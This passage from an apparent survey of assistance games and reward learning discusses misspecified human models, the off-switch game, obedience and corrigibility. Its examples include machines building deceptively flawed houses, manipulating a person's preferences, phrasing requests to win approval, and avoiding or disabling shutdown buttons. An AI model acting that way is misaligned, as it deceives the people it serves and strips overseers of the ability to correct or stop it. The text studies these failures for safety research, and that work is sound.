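This would assume that people's shared judgements about what counts as an error are right, or at least good enough. That seems safe for someone who steps off a kerb without seeing a bus. It is less safe for Allais's questions, where people disagree about what is rational, or for a woman who gives up a career for her family. Even one person's judgements about her own values can change with the order of the questions, so a machine that builds her preferences from those judgements has to select which ones to use.

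### Evidence from inside the planner

The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't determine θ, but none of this shows that people lack a definite reward function. The theorem applies even to Shah and colleagues' simulated people, who had a reward function because the researchers wrote it into the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only a player with the two remaining tens could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. Evidence about how she reaches her decisions could therefore help to distinguish them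 when her behaviour can't.

If we could read the procedure in her head, we could tell whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But we would need to know which quantity in her head represents her chance of winning. Neuroscientists have to work this out without the labels a programmer can give the variables in a program, and they still disagree about whether neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode value or merely correlate with it.

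## What does the machine learn when its model of the person is wrong?

A machine can't infer from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how her wants turn into actions, so someone has to give it a model of how she chooses. Any model simple enough to use will be wrong about real people in some way. The machine then favours whichever θ best fits her behaviour under the wrong model, and more data can make it more confident in that θ.

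### Circular preferences

At a colloquium on CIRL at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, participants looked for cases where the machine fails even with a correct model of the world. In one case, a person chooses among three items. When the machine offers her two at a time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When it offers all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The machine starts with two hypotheses about her rewards and gives them equal probability.

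| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Offering all three items carries a one-point penalty, and A is worthless under both hypotheses, so the machine offers only B and C. The person picks B, and the machine then rates hypothesis 0 as the more likely of the two.

Suppose the machine models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2. It then assigns a 73 per cent probability to her picking B over C under hypothesis 0, and 27 per cent under hypothesis 1. Each time she picks B, the odds of hypothesis 0 grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Five choices of B raise the machine's probability for hypothesis 0 from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent.

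If the machine offered all three items, the evidence would drift the other way. A choice of B would still multiply the odds by e, but a choice of C would divide them by e, and a choice of A would leave them unchanged. Given how often she picks each item, the average change in the logarithm of the odds would be

(1/6) · 0 + (2/6) · 1 + (3/6) · (−1) = −1/6

per choice. Thirty typical choices would leave the machine about 99 per cent sure of hypothesis 1. The other possible menus give different results again.

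| Machine offers | Average change in log odds per choice | Belief in hypothesis 0 after 30 typical choices |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | +1 | over 99.9% |
| A and B | −0.81 | under 0.1% |
| A and C | −0.19 | 0.4% |
| Each pair ten times | 0 | 50% |
| All three | −0.17 | 0.7% |

The person is the same in every row, so the machine's choice of menu determines what it concludes about her. Even the 50 per cent, which looks like sensible uncertainty, is misleading because both hypotheses predict her answers badly. Each gives her thirty answers a probability of about one in a trillion, which is hundreds of times lower than a coin toss would give them. The machine would need a separate check on how well the best hypothesis fits to detect that neither describes her.

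Circular preferences seem to be rare in real people. But the first and last rows conflict for anyone whose choice between B and C changes when A is available, and decoys have that effect on some people.

### The puzzle and the house

The other colloquium examples depend on what CIRL assumes about the person's skill. The machine interprets her actions as her half of the best joint strategy, even if it knows she can't carry out that strategy.

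In one example, a person wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but needs a hint, which the machine could give her. She gives up. The machine models her as an ideal player, who would have found the solution if she wanted it, so it infers that she doesn't want it. If giving a hint has any downside, the machine never gives one, and each time she gives up it becomes more confident that she doesn't want the solution.

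In the other, the machine builds a house, which she either approves or has torn down. An honestly built house has no flaws 80 per cent of the time, but the machine can also build in a way that hides any flaws. A torn-down house is worth 0, and an honest one she approves is worth 10. A deceptive one she approves is worth −100 if she objects to manipulation and 11 if she likes it. The machine expects that anyone who objects to manipulation would have a deceptive house torn down, so when she approves one because she can't see the flaws, it wrongly infers that she likes manipulation.

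The machine can even have a reason to run this experiment. Suppose it starts out undecided about whether she objects to manipulation. It expects an honest house to earn 8 on average and a deceptive one to earn 5.5, so it would build a single house honestly. But if it will build three or more, it expects to earn more by making the first one deceptive, because her reaction should reveal which kind to build afterward. Her approval then leads it to build every later house deceptively, and if she really does object, she loses 100 on each one.

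### Heroin and compound rewards

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about planners and rewards, gives a more disturbing example. If the machine asks a woman whether she wants heroin, she says no. If it forces heroin on her and then asks, she says yes. Suppose the machine can predict both answers and assumes that she knows her θ and is trying to communicate it. One θ that fits both answers gives heroin a negative reward if nobody has forced it on her and a positive reward if someone has. Under that θ, forcing it on her may be the best thing to do.

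Armstrong accepts that an assistance game is slightly safer than learning from the person's behaviour without her cooperation, because it lets her object in advance. But if the machine can already predict her objection, it learns nothing from hearing it, and the compound θ accounts for the objection either way.

The machine can't avoid the problem by never changing anyone's tastes. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Gently persuading her to try them seems fine. But a machine that compares only her answers before and after can't distinguish this from an unacceptable way of changing her mind, so it needs further assumptions about which ways are acceptable.

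In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong formalizes this problem. The machine's first action either manipulates the person or leaves her alone, and this determines which of two reward functions she pursues afterwards. In general, no reward parameter θ in CIRL fits her behaviour, because a CIRL reward depends only on the current state and actions, and the manipulation happened earlier. If rewards can depend on the whole history, a compound θ fits. But it isn't the θ she started with, and the machine can select her goal by choosing whether to manipulate her.

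Whether the machine manipulates her may even depend on an arbitrary scale. Suppose it could earn 10 points under her original reward function and 8 under the one that manipulation would produce, so it leaves her alone. If it doubled every number in the second function, it could earn 16 and would manipulate her instead. Doubling the rewards doesn't change what a perfectly rational person does, so the machine can't learn from her behaviour which scale is right.

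A commenter on the post objects that CIRL may be too inflexible to represent manipulation. The state of the world would need a hidden part that represents the person's mind, which the machine's actions could change. That addition would describe her more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which of her two reward functions the machine should serve.

### Small errors in the model

These examples involve large errors. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one theorem that counts against the hope that a nearly correct model would give nearly correct results, and another that supports it.

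The discouraging theorem applies when actions lie on a continuous scale, like the positions of a dial. However small an error we allow in the model, and whatever data the machine has, there is a possible person who fits within that error but whose θ the machine gets badly wrong. Suppose that people with a high θ usually turn the dial to high numbers. One woman has a θ near 0 but is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to stop extremely close to 0.9. The range is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole still matches the model almost perfectly. If the machine sees her stop there, it infers a high θ, although the observation is strong evidence of a low one. Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

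The encouraging theorem requires a condition called strong log-concavity. It means roughly that if an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it doesn't become more likely again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error.

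Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these can be very loose. For example, if a person has five possible moves, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.8, but the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 50, more than twice the largest possible divergence. The condition can also fail, even in a simple navigation task.

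The experiments by Hong and colleagues were more encouraging than the theory. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping off course or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in θ grew gradually as these biases got stronger. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer θ, the position of the pad, from how people flew. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed skilled play inferred the wrong target. The error fell steadily as the researchers made the machine's model more like the real players. The task was easy in an important respect, though, because θ was a single number that the researchers had set themselves.

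### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model of the person still leave the inferred reward function good enough to use. If the inferred function only has to make the same behaviour optimal as the true one, the Boltzmann model works even when the person's choices don't follow its exponential formula, as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. Someone who usually gives in to temptation doesn't meet this condition. If the inferred function also has to rank every other policy correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors.

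Skalse and Abate assume that the machine knows the person's policy exactly. With limited data, a wrong β can still mislead the machine, so their result is consistent with the evidence that setting β too high is especially harmful.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far off the inferred rewards could be, using a distance from 0 to 1 where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. For any error in the discount factor or in the account of how actions affect the world, however small, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other.

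The cloakroom deposits show how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and considers a reward function that subtracts a 900-point deposit when the person enters a library and adds a 1,000-point refund when she leaves one step later. At 0.9, the refund is worth 900 points when she enters, so the two cancel out and the machine can't tell from her behaviour whether they belong in her reward function. But if her real discount factor is 0.89, the refund is worth only 890, and together they lower the value of each visit by 10 points. If both were a thousand times larger, they would lower it by 10,000. A machine that included such a large deposit and refund and planned with her real discount factor would keep her out of the library, though nothing she did suggested that she disliked it.

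They also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful under any continuous model, including Boltzmann rationality. People with only slight preferences choose nearly at random, whatever those preferences are, so a small error can make the machine mistake someone's reward function for its opposite.

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion partly because they assumed that exactly one θ fits the data best, which rules out undetectable deposits. Skalse and Abate object that real data usually fit many reward functions. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, since two functions with tiny rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

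However, a missing guarantee doesn't mean the machine will usually go wrong. The worst cases may involve reward functions that nobody would consider plausible, such as one with enormous library deposits. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the list of possible reward functions could help, but the list must still include the true one. For a real person, we would need to know a lot about θ before we could safely rule anything out.

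### Biases that help and biases that mislead

The example of the optimist and the dangerous hole comes from *Human irrationality*, which also used simulations to test eight departures from perfect rationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and a distorted sense of gains and losses. The machine watched a person move around a small random environment and tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions she had. When it knew her bias exactly, every departure except the distorted sense of gains and losses could make the inference more accurate than perfect rationality did.

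In a driving simulation, the machine tried to infer which of four reward functions a driver had from the way she merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so the machine did no better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed. The machine then gave the right reward function a geometric mean probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a guess.

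When the machine instead treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs than it had before it saw any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The machine infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one, even though her choice gives no evidence about the distant reward.

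In many cases, a machine that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true even when the machine mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But these were simulated people with one bias each, and real people have several at once.

### Hidden context

The machine's data may also leave out something that affects people's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. It could be a person's mood, the day of the week, the standard she was applying, or, if the machine combines answers from many people, which person gave the answer.

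When a machine fits the Boltzmann formula to comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it provably ranks the options by their Borda count, a score used in some elections. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option. For the person with circular preferences, each of the three items beats one of the others and loses to the other, so a machine that saw every pair equally often would rate all three the same.

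The Borda count reflects how often people prefer something but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks them whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of the students are well off and lose 1 point each by reading about the grants, while the others each gain 20. The information is worth an average of 3.2 points per student, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because most students would rather read something else.

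The same thing can happen with one person. A daily reminder to pack her inhaler might slightly annoy a woman four days out of five and matter enormously on the fifth. If the machine can't distinguish these days, it will learn from her answers to stop reminding her.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the machine usually still ranks the options by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

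The researchers tested the problem on a collection of comparisons that Anthropic had published for training chatbots. In half of the data, people chose the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained models to predict these choices without specifying which standard applied. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

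| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because people rated it highly for helpfulness and poorly for harmlessness. The researchers then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which nearly halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers. When they used the same model's average scores, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from using the low scores.

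A wide range can also be a sign that the machine is missing context. Using only the answers, this model could explain 41 per cent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 63 per cent for helpfulness alone and 53 per cent for harmlessness alone. These figures don't identify the missing context. In an assistance game, the machine might need to know more about the situation, or the person might have no single θ across situations.

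### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A person with a clear goal can also mislead the machine if she is wrong about how the world works. If she avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, the machine may infer that she prefers the longer route. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students, that tested how much people's beliefs affect their feedback.

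Participants helped plan a route for an elf to cross a grid and reach a cookie without falling into any holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf stop and replan. Shaheen and colleagues based the obstacle task on the off-switch game.

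The instructions shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation. A little over half of this shift on maps that looked grassy, and about a third on maps that looked icy, was linked to changes in people's ratings of how likely the elf was to slip near an edge. The ratings didn't capture the rest. Some participants may have done what they thought the instructions called for, although the researchers had worded the instructions as facts about the ground to discourage this.

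The effect of people's beliefs didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't remove it. Even a decision to stop the machine reflects what a person believes as well as what she wants. If a machine assumed that everyone knew how slippery the ground was, it would infer that the two groups had different values. Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a machine on the feedback to measure this error, and the beliefs they gave people were more extreme than many everyday misconceptions.

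In an assistance game, the person and the machine might correct a mistaken belief as they work together. But if she stops the elf whenever it approaches an edge, she never learns that the edge is safe, and her behavior continues to look like a dislike of edges. A machine that allowed for mistaken beliefs could ask her how likely she thinks the elf is to slip, as the researchers did.

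## Do the safety benefits survive if people are only roughly rational?

A machine that is wrong about what a person wants may still do little harm if she can stop it. Supporters of assistance games argue that a machine has a reason to let her do so as long as it is unsure about θ. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this argument as a simple game. It assumes that the person's choices at least roughly follow a utility function, so the argument may fail if they follow it too loosely or if she has no such function.

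### The off-switch game

The machine is considering a plan that would be worth U to the person. She knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine moves first and has three options:

- carry out the plan without giving her a chance to intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her the plan and let her either allow it or switch the machine off.

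The machine's payoff is the same as hers. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan worth U. Deferring to her is then worth E[π(U)U], where E takes the average over the machine's beliefs, because a plan she blocks is worth 0. Without her, the machine would act if the plan's average value was positive and switch itself off if it was negative, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

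Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the machine is deciding whether to reorganise a woman's files. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this would be worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If she is a perfect judge, she allows the plan only when it is good, so deferring yields 6 on average.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, she blocks some good plans, which lowers the expected value of deferring by 6ε, and allows some bad ones, which lowers it by another 4ε. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10ε. This is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4, so the machine should let her decide even if she is wrong 39% of the time.

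The limit of 0.4 is also the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the machine assigns probability p to the plan being good, and p is at least a half, it gains 10(1 − p − ε) by deferring. So when a good plan would help as much as a bad one would hurt, the machine defers to anyone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine overseen by a perfectly rational person never has a reason to disable its off switch, however confident it is in its plan. She will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is a mistake.

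Under Boltzmann rationality, her error rate falls as the stakes rise. With β = 0.2, she misjudges a plan worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, so the machine defers. If the plan were worth only 1 or −1, she would misjudge it 45 per cent of the time, and the machine would do better to act alone. This helps safety, since the machine defers to her when the stakes are high. But it depends on people judging more reliably when more is at stake. The Allais experiments, in which larger prizes led to more inconsistent answers, give reason to doubt that they always do.

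### Approval has to depend on value

If her answer depends only on how the machine words its request, she allows good and bad plans with the same probability, q. Deferring is then worth 2q, which is never more than the 2 the machine gets by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her answer to a lightning strike, which could also switch the machine off without giving any information about whether the plan is good.

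They derive a formula that separates the two effects for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

π′(U) is how steeply her probability of approval rises with the plan's value, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules what the machine would have done by itself. Deferring helps only if the machine is uncertain enough, and her approval rises steeply enough with value, to make up for the times she overrules a good guess.

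Real answers probably depend on both value and wording. Suppose wording alone determines a share m of her answers, she approves half the time in those cases, and she judges the rest correctly. Deferring is then worth 6 − 5m, which is more than acting yields as long as m is below 0.8. So the framing and anchoring experiments don't defeat the argument just by showing that wording matters.

Wording effects do raise a different worry. The machine may be able to choose the wording, so it could always ask permission and still phrase its requests to get a yes. If wording settles half of a person's answers, a neutral request makes deferring worth 3.5, while a request that always wins approval in those cases makes it worth 4. The leading request scores higher because the machine expects its plan to do more good than harm. The machine would do better still with an explanation that helped her judge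 the plan, but it may not have one.

All of these calculations require U to have a value. Suppose a machine plans to accept a job in Lisbon for a woman who can't rank Lisbon against staying where she is. Neither a yes nor a no from her would be an error, so her error rate and the gain from deferring are undefined, although *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models shutdown for people who leave some options unranked. A similar problem arises when preferences change with context. In the food bank example, raising the gift from £5 to £50 was worth −1.5 to the woman when she was alone and +1 when she was with friends. A machine has to decide which of these counts as U before it can tell whether to trust her answer.

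Still, the off-switch argument requires only the sign and rough size of U for the plan in question, which is much less than a complete θ. The woman looking for a holiday cottage may have no exact rate at which she would trade quiet for money, but she knows that her father can't get his wheelchair up a flight of steps. If the machine is about to book a cottage with steps, her refusal is informative. The plans people most need to stop are probably often like this, because a disaster is bad under any plausible weighting of what they care about.

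### Different kinds of error

Boltzmann rationality and bell curves are convenient assumptions that people may not satisfy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes both. It points out that a person who can give only two answers behaves as if she sometimes maximised her utility function and sometimes its exact opposite, whatever the cause of her mistakes. The machine then needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the plan's average value if good and if bad, and the person's accuracy in each case.

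This makes it easy to compare people who make different mistakes about the same plan. Acting without asking is worth 2 in every row.

| How the person decides | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 |
| Allows every good plan and half of the bad ones | 4 |
| Blocks every bad plan and half of the good ones | 3 |
| Allows everything | 2 |
| Blocks every bad plan and three quarters of the good ones | 1.5 |

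The person in the last row never lets a harmful plan through, but her caution gives the machine a reason to bypass her. Whether that is a safety failure depends on how much we trust the machine's estimate that its plans are usually good.

If a plan looks bad on average, the machine will either defer to the person or switch itself off, so her poor judgement doesn't lead it to override her. Suppose a plan has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −1,000, which makes it worth −40.5 on average. The machine defers to the person if she is wrong less than about 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise shuts down.

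Systematic biases do no more damage here than random slips if the machine has accurate rates for each kind of error, because the cause of an error makes no difference. But the machine can't learn that someone blocks half of the good plans without information about which plans were good. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't be learned from the person's behaviour alone, so the machine also needs an assumption about when people are right.

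### How deference fades

As the machine learns what a person wants, it becomes less likely to be wrong, so her judgement adds less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from deferring to a rational person falls towards zero as the machine's uncertainty shrinks. With an imperfect person, the gain turns negative. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

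The change can happen after a single approval. Suppose the machine in the filing example knows that the woman is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It starts out 60 per cent sure that its plan is good, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Her approval multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, to 13.5 to 1, so the machine is now 93 per cent sure. If the same plan comes up again, the machine has a 7 per cent chance of being wrong and she has a 10 per cent chance, so it does better not to ask her that time.

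This is sensible if the machine's model of her is right. But if she approved because of the wording, her answer contained no information, and the chance that the plan is good is still 60 per cent. The machine has stopped asking because of that answer. Errors in the learned reward have the same effect whenever a wrong model makes the machine more confident as it gathers data.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models learning and deference together. The person first communicates some of her preferences, and the machine fits a model to them, then decides whether to do nothing, act or defer. The machine never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, but if she is boundedly rational, it leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utilities. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't use learning methods that give a single best estimate with no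 measure of uncertainty.

A machine kept permanently unsure would be of little use, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a machine for an unknown customer. The machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also note that in the game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If there were another source, the machine might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide.

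### Obedience and its cost

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a machine must sometimes disobey a person to help her more. In their model, the person orders an action in each round, and the machine can follow the order or do something else. If the machine has a correct model, acting on its average estimate of θ yields at least as much reward as obeying every order, and strictly more unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, the machine follows an order only when it is for the best available action. The less rational the person is, the more reward the machine eventually gains by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn from her noisier orders.

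These results require θ to be among the possibilities the machine considers. Suppose a heating system can set a room to 15, 20 or 25 degrees, and it assumes that the value of warmth to the occupant either rises steadily or falls steadily with temperature. Then 25 is best if she likes warmth and 15 is best if she dislikes it, so no θ makes 20 the best setting unless she doesn't care at all. The system will therefore treat every order for 20 degrees as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

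Milli and colleagues tested errors of this kind on simulated people, each with a randomly drawn θ and ten possible actions described by features such as temperature. When the machine's model left out features that mattered to the person, it obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a machine that obeyed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full benefit. They recommend including too many features rather than too few. For someone whose values depend on context, the model would have to include many details of the setting, so the machine would need more data before it could help much.

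They also found that a less exact method can be safer. A machine that picks the single θ that best fits a person's orders takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes, because a wrong level only rescales its estimate of θ. A machine that averages over all possible θs does better when its model is right, but a wrong noise level can change its actions.

The method that picks the best fit also provides a way to detect a bad model. If the model is good, the machine should nearly always agree with any single order considered by itself. Milli and colleagues had the machine obey the first ten orders while checking whether it agreed with each one, and keep obeying if it disagreed too often. The check improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them otherwise.

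It would catch the heating system's mistake. It probably wouldn't catch a person who has no stable θ, because it considers each order separately. Someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A gives three orders that each make sense under some θ. The same is true of each order from someone whose priorities change between home and the office. To detect either person, the machine would have to check whether one θ fits all of that person's orders.

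### Errors in the machine's design

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the argument for deference is least reliable when something has gone wrong inside the machine, which is when people most need an off switch. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is also a one in ten chance, which the machine doesn't account for, that a programmer's sign error makes it count the −50 as +54.

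With the wrong sign, the risky action looks better than the safe one under both values of θ. The machine can still be unsure about θ, but no order from the person could change its decision. In 5 per cent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in each of those games lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person does.

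An off button doesn't help, because no θ in the faulty machine's model makes pressing it the right choice. If the designers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

A faulty machine that is hard-coded to shut down when the button is pressed will still avoid situations in which the person can press it, if it is able to. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working well. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing removes most of the incentive to avoid the button, but even a small advantage or disadvantage then determines whether the machine avoids it. For example, the machine would avoid the button if doing so let it reuse the button's parts.

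Carey also constructs a case that Milli and colleagues' check fails to catch. Suppose the machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good action every time, predicts her choices perfectly, passes the check, and then performs the bad one.

If a person has no θ, even a flawlessly programmed machine is in a similar position, because every hypothesis on its list is wrong. The machine may still have a reason to respect her refusals if its list includes hypotheses under which each of them makes sense. But the theorems no longer guarantee this, because they assume that the machine's beliefs about θ are correct.

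*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a flaw, as Carey suggests. They disagree less than this implies, because Milli and colleagues want machines eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but say machines should err on the side of obedience while models of people remain poor.

Carey's preferred solution is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. It doesn't require people to be rational, or even to have a reward function. But it is hard to build a machine that has no incentive to remove the module. *Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gave machines a reason to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible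 Agents* (2025) claims a guarantee for a newer version of the off-switch game, in which the person and the machine may see different parts of the situation. It does this by directly specifying a small set of utilities for the machine.

### Helping people who make mistakes

Assistance games are also supposed to make machines more helpful. Solving one exactly is slow, because the machine has to consider what the person would do under each possible θ. With four actions and ten values of θ, there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign an action to each value. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces this work by an exponential factor and doesn't require the person to be rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the person's best strategy included teaching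 the machine, and the machine did better by interpreting her actions as lessons.

The shortcut works only because the person knows θ, so the method can handle people who pursue what they want imperfectly, but not people who don't know what they want.

Chan and colleagues studied such people with the assistive bandit, the model in which someone tries desk layouts to find out which suits her. Each simulated learner had 50 rounds with four slot machines, which gave one point or nothing at randomly drawn odds. The table shows how many points a robot's help added or took away, depending on whether the robot had been trained with the right model of the learner or with one that assumed she already knew the best machine and sometimes chose another by mistake.

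| How the learner chooses | Right model | Assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

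When the robot assumed that the learner already knew what she wanted, it was worse than no help in every case but one. The exception is mildly encouraging, because researchers have used the learner's strategy in that case as a model of how people play such games. The near-optimal learner lost a little even when the robot had the right model of her, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot.

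A learner who sticks with a machine after a win and switches after a loss plays badly alone, because she abandons even the best machine whenever it fails to pay. With a robot's help, she scored only 3.5 points less than she would have by always playing the best machine, compared with 3.2 points less for the best unassisted learner. Her requests are easy to interpret because she asks for the same machine again if it paid and a different one if it didn't. Across a dozen learning strategies, the more a learner's early requests revealed about which machine was best, the better she and the robot did together (a correlation of −0.82 between information and missed reward).

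The same principle explains the off-switch result. A person's decisions help the machine to the extent that they carry information about what is good for her, and irrational decisions can carry plenty. But there has to be a fact about what is good for her. In the simulations, that fact was the payout rates, which stayed fixed while she learned. Trying a desk layout, however, might change which layouts she likes, and the model leaves that out.

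### Building to a plan

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game with the human Minecraft players described earlier. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

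The assistant could learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke an extra block, it removed the rest. This is a modest form of deference, but the study didn't test whether the assistant would let a player switch it off.

The experiment is also a rare test of Boltzmann rationality with a known θ. Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated builders to maximise reward, one of them with a method that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and compared them with people who had the same goal. After five minutes, the simulated builders had completed 96 or 97 per cent of the house and the people 42 per cent. The approximately Boltzmann-rational builder scored 12.2 on a measure of prediction error, while a model that imitated recordings of players scored 1.9. So the reward function was a poor guide to what people did next, even when everyone agreed on it. The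 final assistant trained with a model that combined imitation and planning.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, examines whether a person can correct a robot that starts out with the wrong idea of the goal. The person and the robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The goal is one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

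Suppose the robot gives the low shape a 25 per cent chance and assumes that she acts as if she were working alone. If she wants the low shape, she will certainly put her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, she will do so half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the low shape becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 · ½) = 0.4

The tall shape still seems more likely to the robot, so it puts its block on top. If she had started on top, she would only have confirmed its mistake. So she can't get the low shape, however rational the robot thinks she is, and the same is true whenever its initial belief in the low shape is below one third.

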